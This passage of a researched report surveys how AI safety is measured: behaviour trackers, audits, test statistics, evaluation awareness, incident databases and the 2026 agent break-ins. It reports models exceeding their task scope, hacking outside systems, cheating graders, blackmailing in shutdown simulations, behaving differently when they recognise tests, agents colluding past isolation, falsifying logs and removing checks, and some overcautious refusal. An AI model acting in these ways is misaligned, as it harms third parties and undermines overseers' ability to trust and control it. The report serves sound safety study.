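Other tests look for unprompted deception or unauthorised actions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models security work in a simulated environment and recorded whether they attacked targets outside the scope of the task. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs. In its reasoning, it often noted the limits on the task, then exceeded them. It attacked out-of-scope targets much less often when the researchers told it that anything not listed was out of scope, so unclear instructions probably account for part of the 29.2%.

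These scores need not rise together. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports mixed results. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than Anthropic's own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 readily helped with requests to plan terrorist attacks. When OpenAI tested for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. This improved their honesty by avoiding false statements, but it made them less useful.

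### Two public trackers

On 1 December 2026 two companies launched public trackers of model behaviour. The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis mostly measures refusals. Its four public evaluations are FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. The company's own test, AA-Safety-Adversarial, checks whether models still refuse under common attack techniques.

If the index counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would get the highest score. Artificial Analysis therefore adds harmless requests of the same type and combines the two results in a mean that gives refusals more weight. The simplest such mean is

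S = wR + (1 − w)C

where R is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, C is the share of harmless requests that it answers, and w is a weight above one half. Take w = 2/3 as an illustration. A model that refuses everything would then score 67%. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones scores 90%, and so does a model that manages 90% on both. The first lets through half as many harmful requests as the second but turns away twice as many legitimate ones. A school and a chemistry laboratory might reasonably choose differently between them, and the combined score would not help either.

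The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and privacy, where it depends on context. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without safety filters. An attacker would also run them without filters, but a business that adds its own filter to an open model should expect better results than the score implies.

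Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is broader, with 17 benchmarks covering dangers from chemical weapons to flattery, and 78 reports on individual models. The 25 scenarios in the reward-hacking test span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report this.

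Gray Swan publishes these rates for three recent models (lower is better):

| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Chemical safeguards broken, per attempt | Biological safeguards broken, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The seven lowest cheating rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap between these rates and Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% is much too large to be chance, but small differences mean little. Because the score is an average over 25 scenarios, a model that cheated only once, in one of five runs of a single scenario, would score 0.8%. Cheating in one more run could reverse the order of the two OpenAI models.

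The trackers are less useful for general claims about types of model. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, stresses that open-weight models did worst in Gray Swan's tests. But *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, which summarises results from another monitoring platform, reports that open and proprietary models are about equally safe, except on biological risks. The two platforms use different tests and different sets of models, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

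Neither tracker is entirely separate from the industry it measures. Artificial Analysis launched its index alongside a list of risks for businesses, which it drew up with Nvidia and Microsoft, supported by 24 other organisations. Industry partners, several of which make AI models, identified the harms that concerned them most. Gray Swan is one of the 24, so the trackers are not fully independent of each other either. Gray Swan also credits Meta on its reward-hacking test. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and an OpenAI model now leads that test. None of this shows bias, and Gray Swan has an independence policy. But because its questions are private, outsiders cannot check whether they favour anyone.

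### Are newer models behaving better?

The trackers are too new to show much of a trend. Better evidence comes from automated audits, which developers run on successive models. At Anthropic, an AI auditor receives a scenario, such as one where the model being tested is an assistant for shopping on the dark web or faces shutdown unless it harms people. The auditor acts out the scenario with the model and tries to make it misbehave. A separate AI judge then scores the transcript.

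Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, drew an encouraging conclusion from these audits in January 2026. Jan Leike leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. A year earlier, developers had begun to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and he feared that this would teach models to pursue goals of their own and hide them. Some early signs were bad. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests, o1 often deceived its testers, and most models of that period would blackmail people in simulations to avoid being shut down.

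Audit results then improved for two generations in a row. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude 4 models from May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5. Leike was most impressed by how little effort the improvement took. Anthropic added some training data aimed at blackmail and similar behaviour, which fell to practically zero in its tests from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. He concluded that alignment was unsolved but looked increasingly solvable.

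That result is good evidence that developers can remove a fault once they have found it. It is weaker evidence about faults that nobody has looked for, because Anthropic trained against the behaviour it then measured. Another problem, raised by a reader who replied to Leike, is that closely related models tend to make the same mistakes, so they are poorly suited to catching one another's. The reader was writing about automated research, but the point also applies to an audit in which one developer's models are the auditor, subject and judge.

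The improvement changed some experts' minds. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. He was more optimistic partly because current models were better aligned than he had expected.

Other researchers accept the audit results but doubt they will hold for stronger models. Two months before Leike, Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models were pretty well aligned but that he remained very worried about future ones. Ryan Greenblatt told Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. Leike largely agrees, and describes present work as alignment "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what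 models produce. All three expect alignment to become difficult when people can no longer do so, and no audit of today's models can test that.

Tests of OpenAI's models gave mixed evidence over the rest of 2026. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra set off about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In AISI's simulation, however, Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which was tested in fewer runs, Financial Express reports. Astra may behave better in ordinary work but worse when a task gives it an incentive to exceed its instructions. It is also more capable, and a weaker model might fail to complete the attack even if it were just as inclined to attempt it.

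In September, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* that OpenAI did not believe the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

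The decision shows that a bad result on a behaviour test can stop a release, and that alignment does not improve with every model. OpenAI did release GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's safety report, which found the new model similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. The same model has Gray Swan's lowest cheating rate. Mowshowitz regards unchanged scores as a step backwards, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve.

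### How much a clean test can prove

Suppose a model completes 1,000 test runs without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^1000. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. For n clean runs,

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 runs, p is about 0.3%. That sounds reassuring until one multiplies it by the number of times people use a popular model:

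| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures at that rate in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |

Even if a model never fails, its developer needs about 3 million test runs to show that it fails less than once in a million uses. A single failure during testing raises the requirement to about 4.7 million runs.

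The runs must also be independent. A tester could reach 1,000 runs by repeating 25 scenarios 40 times each. If the model nearly always does the same thing in a given scenario, the repeats add almost no information. The tester then has closer to 25 observations, and the upper limit is about 11%.

Even 3 million independent runs would prove little if they did not resemble real use. The formula gives a limit only for the kinds of situation that the tester sampled, and people who write tests can include only situations they think of. OpenAI's simulation partly avoids this problem because it uses real tasks. A fault that never appeared in 54,000 of them would probably affect fewer than one task in 18,000 in work like that of OpenAI's staff, but it could be much more common among the public.

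Tests by attackers, by contrast, concentrate on cases harder than most real use. A model that withstands 1,000 skilled attacks probably has a failure rate well below 0.3% in ordinary use, but the formula can't be used to calculate how far below.

### What safety benchmarks leave out

Few published safety tests include such a calculation. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and compared them with the methods engineers use for risk. Engineers state how uncertain they are about the probability and severity of a failure, whereas AI safety benchmarks typically report a single figure with no confidence interval.

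The reviewers first sorted the 210 benchmarks by the kind of risk they covered. Most of them, 170 (81%), tested only for known problems, using examples fixed in advance, such as a standard list of jailbreaks. Another 33 searched for new forms of problems that researchers already expected. Five covered faults that researchers in other branches of machine learning had documented but safety testers had mostly ignored, such as the loss of accuracy when a model is given data unlike its training data. Only two were designed in a way that might reveal wholly unforeseen problems. Only 72 of the benchmarks stated which risks they covered and which they did not.

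Most benchmarks also did not measure how severe failures were. In 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result was a pass rate, so a rude remark and a usable recipe for poison could each count as one failure. Only 36 distinguished more serious harms from less serious ones, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

Pass rates also ignore how often each kind of request comes up. Yu and colleagues suggest a correction:

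calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

One paper weights the failure rates of Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, by how common each kind of request is in a public collection of chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or abuse. Self-harm made up 0.05% of real requests and hate 0.14%. The weighted rates are about 11 and 69 failures per million requests, so failures involving hate or abuse should occur about six times as often as those involving self-harm. The correction assumes that people word their requests much as the testers did, and it leaves out severity, but it is a clear improvement on comparing raw refusal rates.

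The remaining fault is that the scores do not measure harm directly. Yu and colleagues point out that a model with half the toxicity score does not necessarily do half the harm. Benchmarks measure text, and the harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. A model can also pass a test because it lacks the ability being tested, as GPT-2 would on any test for help with weapon design.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

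A model can also improve on a safety test simply because it has become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave that name to the practice of presenting such gains as progress in safety, and proposed a way to detect it. They combined the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model. The score is a weighted sum, like the linear models that Dawes studied, but its weights are chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible (statisticians call this the first principal component). They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking.

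Scores on many tests described as safety tests correlated closely with capability. These included TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which checks whether a model can predict ordinary moral judgements. Both reward knowledge, and larger models have more of it. Scores on tests of bias, flattery and resistance to jailbreaks had little or no correlation with capability. More capable models were rated more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

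Even small choices in scoring affected the results. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The Brier score improved with capability because it rewards accuracy as well as calibration, while a measure of calibration error alone did not improve.

A test can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with capability. If larger models do repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit, whatever the cause. But the improvement is not evidence that safety research caused it or needs more money, since the score would have risen anyway. Ren and colleagues recommended that people who create a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

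In later results, capability seems to help on some tests and hurt on others. In Anthropic's audits of its four late-2026 models, the larger models behaved better, but four models would fall in that order by chance one time in 24. In AISI's simulation, the more capable models behaved worse. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* identifies the models with the riskiest combinations of capability and safety, those for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Most of them were reasoning models, so progress in reasoning had not brought matching safety. These differences are a good reason to check each test separately and to be wary of any index that averages them.

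### Models that recognise tests

All of these tests rely on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. The main threat to that assumption is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to say which were from tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the models, with 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A human comparison group scored 0.92.

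By late 2026 OpenAI had measured how often its models raised, unprompted, the possibility that they were being tested. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in comparable real work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones, so they sometimes mistook real work for a test.

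Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models they studied did worse in the test than in real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although most people would expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test. The likely explanation is that many of the models misjudged what the test was for. Some mistook a warning for a prompt injection and thought the testers wanted them to ignore it. Runs in which the model made this mistake succeeded 22.8% of the time, compared with 61.3% for runs in which it guessed the right purpose. In a follow-up experiment, telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them a correct or an incorrect purpose moved their scores substantially in opposite directions. The evidence is limited because the study covered only six models and the test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

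Awareness can therefore bias a result in either direction. It can also create a trend where none exists. Let a be the share of test runs that a model recognises as tests, m_1 its rate of misbehaviour when it recognises one, and m_0 its rate when it does not. The measured rate is

m = a × m_1 + (1 − a) × m_0

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the test runs it recognises as tests and 2% of the rest. If the next generation misbehaves at the same rates but recognises 90% of tests instead of 50%, the measured rate falls from 1.05% to 0.29%. The developer would report that misbehaviour had fallen by almost three-quarters, even though users would see as much of it as before.

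Claude Fable 5.2 may have become better at noticing when it is being tested for cheating, and only a little more honest. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model tasks with deliberate opportunities to cheat. It cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. peralice then took one of the tasks where Fable 5.2 had cheated and added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of taking shortcuts fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also exploited unintended flaws in the grader of an ordinary programming task, and it seemed about as ready as Opus 5.5 to take advantage of weak grading.

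peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and toned down the original title after a commenter objected. The result also seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen, who found that merely mentioning a test changed nothing, possibly because peralice's added line also mentioned agent behaviour, which hints at the test's purpose.

Leike reported more reassuring evidence about earlier models. Anthropic found that one set of training data had made Opus 4.5 much more likely to suspect it was being tested, and removed that data. The resulting model was both less suspicious and less misaligned, whereas one would expect more misalignment if suspicion had been suppressing its misbehaviour. His team also examined models' internal workings to estimate the effect of test awareness, and judged it small compared with the progress made in 2025. He did not claim the same for other companies'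 models, and newer models recognise tests more easily.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, accepts that the problem is growing. As Infobae summarises it, each generation of models is better at spotting artificial data, inconsistent responses from software tools, and obstacles that look like bait, so a setting that seemed real to one model may look fake to the next. Models can even recognise simulations that OpenAI builds from real conversations if a simulated tool responds oddly. The company warns that tests may overstate or understate misbehaviour in real use, but still finds fixed tests helpful for comparing models and catching recurring faults.

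Researchers may undercount how often models recognise that they are being tested. They usually count by reading a model's written reasoning, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it there. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6 Astra was already aware of many tests, sometimes without saying so, and OpenAI found more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

Evaluators have responded by trying to make tests more realistic and by comparing results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and in its own offices, and gives AI auditors large amounts of computing power to search for faults. Infobae reports that these auditors found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them, and fabricating records without telling the user. Such searches show what can go wrong, but, as РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности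 ИИ* points out, they do not show how often it happens in real use.

Outside evaluators are also getting closer access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that let them examine training data and versions of a model from different stages of training. Evaluators can use these to look for when a model began to recognise tests and which data caused this. But the agreements limit what evaluators may publish, and Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

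## Incident records

Incident records list cases in which an AI system has caused harm or come close to it. They avoid the main weakness of behaviour tests, which is that a test may not resemble real use. But a case enters the public record only if somebody notices and discloses it, and in 2026 that sometimes took months.

### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, publicly records cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. People submit cases, often from journalism, and human editors decide whether AI was involved enough to count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey, reports 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The yearly total stayed below 100 until 2022. Editing makes the records more reliable but slows additions, and the coverage favours English-language media and prominent cases.

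The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, relies on software instead. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor separates incidents, where harm happened, from hazards, where it could have. AI writes the summaries and the reasons for each classification. The monthly count of incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. At that average, the monitor records as many incidents in about five weeks as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

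MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to sort them by type of risk, cause and severity. These categories help people see which kinds of harm are growing. The tracker isn't independent evidence that harm as a whole is growing, because it counts the same cases as the database.

Automatic collection can also count a case twice. The OECD monitor has two entries for the same three break-ins by Anthropic's models during testing. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (OECD, 2026) is dated 30 July, the day Anthropic disclosed the break-ins. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (OECD, 2026) is dated 1 September, the day after Anthropic described its security changes.

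### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

The number of incidents in a database depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = U × h × p

The number of incidents in a database depends on how much people use AI (U), the number of harmful incidents per unit of use (h), and the chance that an incident reaches the database (p). People who cite a rising count as evidence of danger usually mean that h has risen.

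The AI Incident Database's total grew by 55% in 2025. If AI use doubled and the share of incidents reported stayed the same, the rate of incidents per use fell by 22%. If journalists also became 20% more likely to report each incident, the rate fell by 35%. But if use grew by only a quarter and reporting did not change, the rate rose by 24%. Researchers cannot tell from the total which of these happened.

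Changes in method also affect p. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a different method for entries made before November 2024, so a trend that crosses that month may partly reflect the change. Editors of the AI Incident Database keep adding cases to past years, so its 2025 total may still grow. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and synthetic media, and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage while others shrink or fluctuate. A theme's share can grow because the harm has spread or because news editors have become more interested in it.

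One correction is to divide the number of incidents by the total amount of AI news. In a presentation on its monitor, the OECD reports that the number of incidents is rising but that their share of all detected AI-related events is stable. This is good evidence that growing press attention explains much of the rise. It is weaker evidence about danger, because news coverage does not measure how much people use AI. If AI use grew tenfold while news coverage of AI doubled, a stable share would mean that recorded incidents per use had fallen by 80%.

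Surveys offer a better denominator, the number of organisations asked. In a survey of business leaders by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those reporting incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. The organisations probably used AI more in 2025, and their leaders could report only the incidents they knew about.

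Aircraft incident rates are usually calculated per flight or per hour flown. The nearest equivalent for AI agents would be hours of work at a given level of access, with separate figures for agents with and without access to the open internet. Developers could calculate much of this from their own logs, but outsiders could not.

### Event dates and disclosure dates

During 2026 AI agents repeatedly reached outside computer systems without permission, often while somebody was testing their hacking skills. Some of the cases became public within days, while others took months:

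| Case | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems during a test | January | September |
| Three other Claude models break into three organisations during tests | From April | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini reaches an outside system | May | September |
| An AI agent reaches Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | September |
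| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data | 11 to 13 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Agents in a UK government test target real people and organisations | 25 to 28 July | 4 August |

At least four of these break-ins had happened by the end of June, but the public did not know about any of them. A chart of break-ins by disclosure date would show none for six months and then a surge. Someone using it to judge whether a model released in the spring had made matters worse would have had no data until the summer.

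Anthropic's delay in reporting its incidents came mostly from not having noticed them. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It identified all three break-ins by the next day and published them six days later. Two of the organisations had not detected anything before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. A database that relied on reports from victims would probably have missed these cases.

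The first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed the January break-in because it left out a batch that had also had internet access. Anthropic (2026) then scanned about 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious. Part of the surge in disclosures therefore came from one company searching for incidents in response to another's announcement. The lack of earlier cases in the record is weak evidence that none occurred.

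### From a count to a rate

The UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts by seven models at a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. Because AISI knew the total number of attempts, we can calculate a rate as well as a count. The rate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 14% if the runs were independent.

They were not independent. One agent left public messages, accounts and other material for agents working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them. The true uncertainty is therefore greater than the interval suggests. The rate also varied widely by model:

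| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The headline figure would have been 21% if AISI had tested only Mythos 5, and about 1% if it had left Mythos 5 out. Neither rate applies to ordinary use, because AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the exercise's intended scope to solve it, but agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too.

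Anthropic's first search found three break-ins across 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one run in 23,500. AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times as high. Most of the gap probably comes from what each organisation counted. AISI's agents all had internet access, and AISI counted unsuccessful attempts. Anthropic looked for successful break-ins, and its total included every run in which Claude might have obtained access. AISI's figure is the better starting point for predicting what the next agent with open internet access will do, while Anthropic's is more useful for judging how often its own tests went badly wrong.

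AISI catalogued 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs and treated them as one incident, since most came from a single sustained effort by one agent. A database could reasonably record 1, 10 or 19 incidents, depending on whether it counts the whole case, the runs or the actions.

### What a close investigation adds

The attack on Hugging Face counts as one incident in any database. Between late July and mid-August, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spend six days on site studying the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

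The investigators could also explain how it started. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each must break into a program through one particular flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, found traces of other agents, and began working together. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to learn something useful to the group.

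The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. They did not need to steal the answers, because they had already worked out how to produce them, but they believed that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built that check, so the answers alone would have been enough.

The motive matters for choosing a remedy. Securing the answers better would probably not have prevented the attack. Removing the impossible tasks would have taken away much of the motive, and separating the agents properly would have stopped hundreds of them from acting together. A count of incidents does not help a company choose between these measures.

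Over 7% of the transcripts also contained records that agents had falsified. All the examples the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. But investigators rely on such logs to reconstruct what happened, and more skilful falsification could make them unreliable.

An investigation has its own weaknesses as evidence. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, which excluded earlier incidents in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. It could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had around 1,300 very long transcripts and gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and they could not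 rule out that it had misled them. They also acknowledge that not wanting to deter companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their editing and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

They also did not trace the behaviour to training. METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months. Few cases will be investigated this thoroughly, and those will be the most alarming ones, so investigations cannot show how common a problem is.

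Later investigation can correct the first explanation of an incident. In July Anthropic described its models' break-ins at real companies as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Its prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, and the models wrote in their reasoning that the companies were part of a simulation. Anthropic then changed the evidence the models saw and reran them from various points in the transcripts. Mythos 5 still attacked when the setting looked more real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue. The OECD's two entries, written from earlier news reports, give only the misconfigured test environment as the cause.

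The reruns also showed how much the outcome of a single case depends on chance. Anthropic's unreleased research model had stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. The company first presented this as an encouraging sign, but in most of the reruns the model continued the attack.

Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case to test other models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement, but a simulation brings back the problem that models may behave differently when they think a situation is not real. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated.

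### The Texas City explosion

Even a perfect count of incidents could mislead people about the risk of a disaster if most incidents were of a different kind. On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent and caught fire.

BP had judged safety at its American refineries mainly by personal-injury rates, which had been improving. In 2007 an independent panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken this improvement for evidence of good process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials and equipment under control. Many personal injuries come from falls, vehicles and tools, and a company can prevent them with handrails and training without reducing the risk of an explosion.

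More relevant warnings were available. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the same vent had released flammable material in eight serious earlier incidents, and that the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most start-ups. BP had investigated only three of the eight releases and none of the abnormal start-ups.

AI incident databases may have a similar blind spot. Stanford HAI's three example cases from 2025 were hate speech from the chatbot Grok, romance scams using fake videos of a Chinese actor, and counterfeit shopping websites. These harms are real and worth counting, but a developer could reduce all of them and still be unable to contain its own agents, because the causes are different. A single total for "AI incidents" is therefore a poor indicator of catastrophic risk, whether it rises or falls.

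Drawing on safety engineering, Dobbe (2025) argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that safety belongs to a whole system of technology, people and organisations, and should not be equated with the reliability of a model. AISI's case fits this view. An agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented fake people to vouch for it, but failed because a volunteer maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

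### Near misses and reporting duties

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The earlier releases at Texas City and the rejected code were both near misses. Near misses are useful because they happen more often than disasters and can have the same causes.

To collect records of incidents that harmed nobody, AI developers would first have to agree on which events to report. Sensible candidates include cases where an agent acts on a system outside its task, gets around a monitor, or turns out to have had internet access that its developer thought it lacked. Developers would also have to search their logs routinely, since Anthropic's cases show that nobody else may notice such events. Each report would need the dates when the event happened, was discovered and was disclosed. Developers would also have to publish the number of runs or hours at each level of access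 so that others could calculate a rate.

Staff must also be able to report without fear. In American aviation, pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A company that expects bad publicity from each disclosure has a reason not to look hard for incidents. Because the number of reports depends on willingness to look for and disclose problems, a rise in near-miss reports may be good news in the first few years. A regulator who set a target for lowering that number would probably reduce reporting without reducing the number of events.

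Leading indicators would measure precautions, such as the share of test environments whose isolation somebody has checked and the share of runs under live monitoring. Anthropic says both precautions could have helped expose its problem sooner. The time between an event and its detection is another good candidate. AISI's security team raised the alarm three days after the unauthorised activity began, while Anthropic took at least seven weeks longer to find any of the spring break-ins.

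The laws in force in 2026 require developers to report only some incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most categories of incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines by harm to health, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

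Many near misses would fall outside both laws, and neither law requires developers to publish how many runs they carried out, which is needed to calculate an incident rate. The laws' duties fall on developers, so they don't cover government testers such as AISI. California's deadline starts at discovery, so it doesn't shorten the time between an incident and its discovery, which was the longest delay in these cases. Anthropic would have easily met a 15-day limit for the break-ins it found in July, although the earliest dated from April.

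## Safety scorecards for AI companies

Safety scorecards grade companies on their precautions, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting employees who raise concerns, whereas incident reports record what has already gone wrong. The most widely reported scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. Its fourth edition, Summer 2026, appeared in July and was still the latest the institute listed at the start of December.

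### How the index produces a grade

The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, from company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey that five of the companies answered. They sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains and sent it to seven outside experts. Each expert gave every company one letter grade per domain, but only for domains in their own field, and decided how much each indicator should count.

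The institute then turned the letters into numbers (A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3, and so on down to 0 for F). It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and averaged the six domains with equal weight:

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 |
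| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 |
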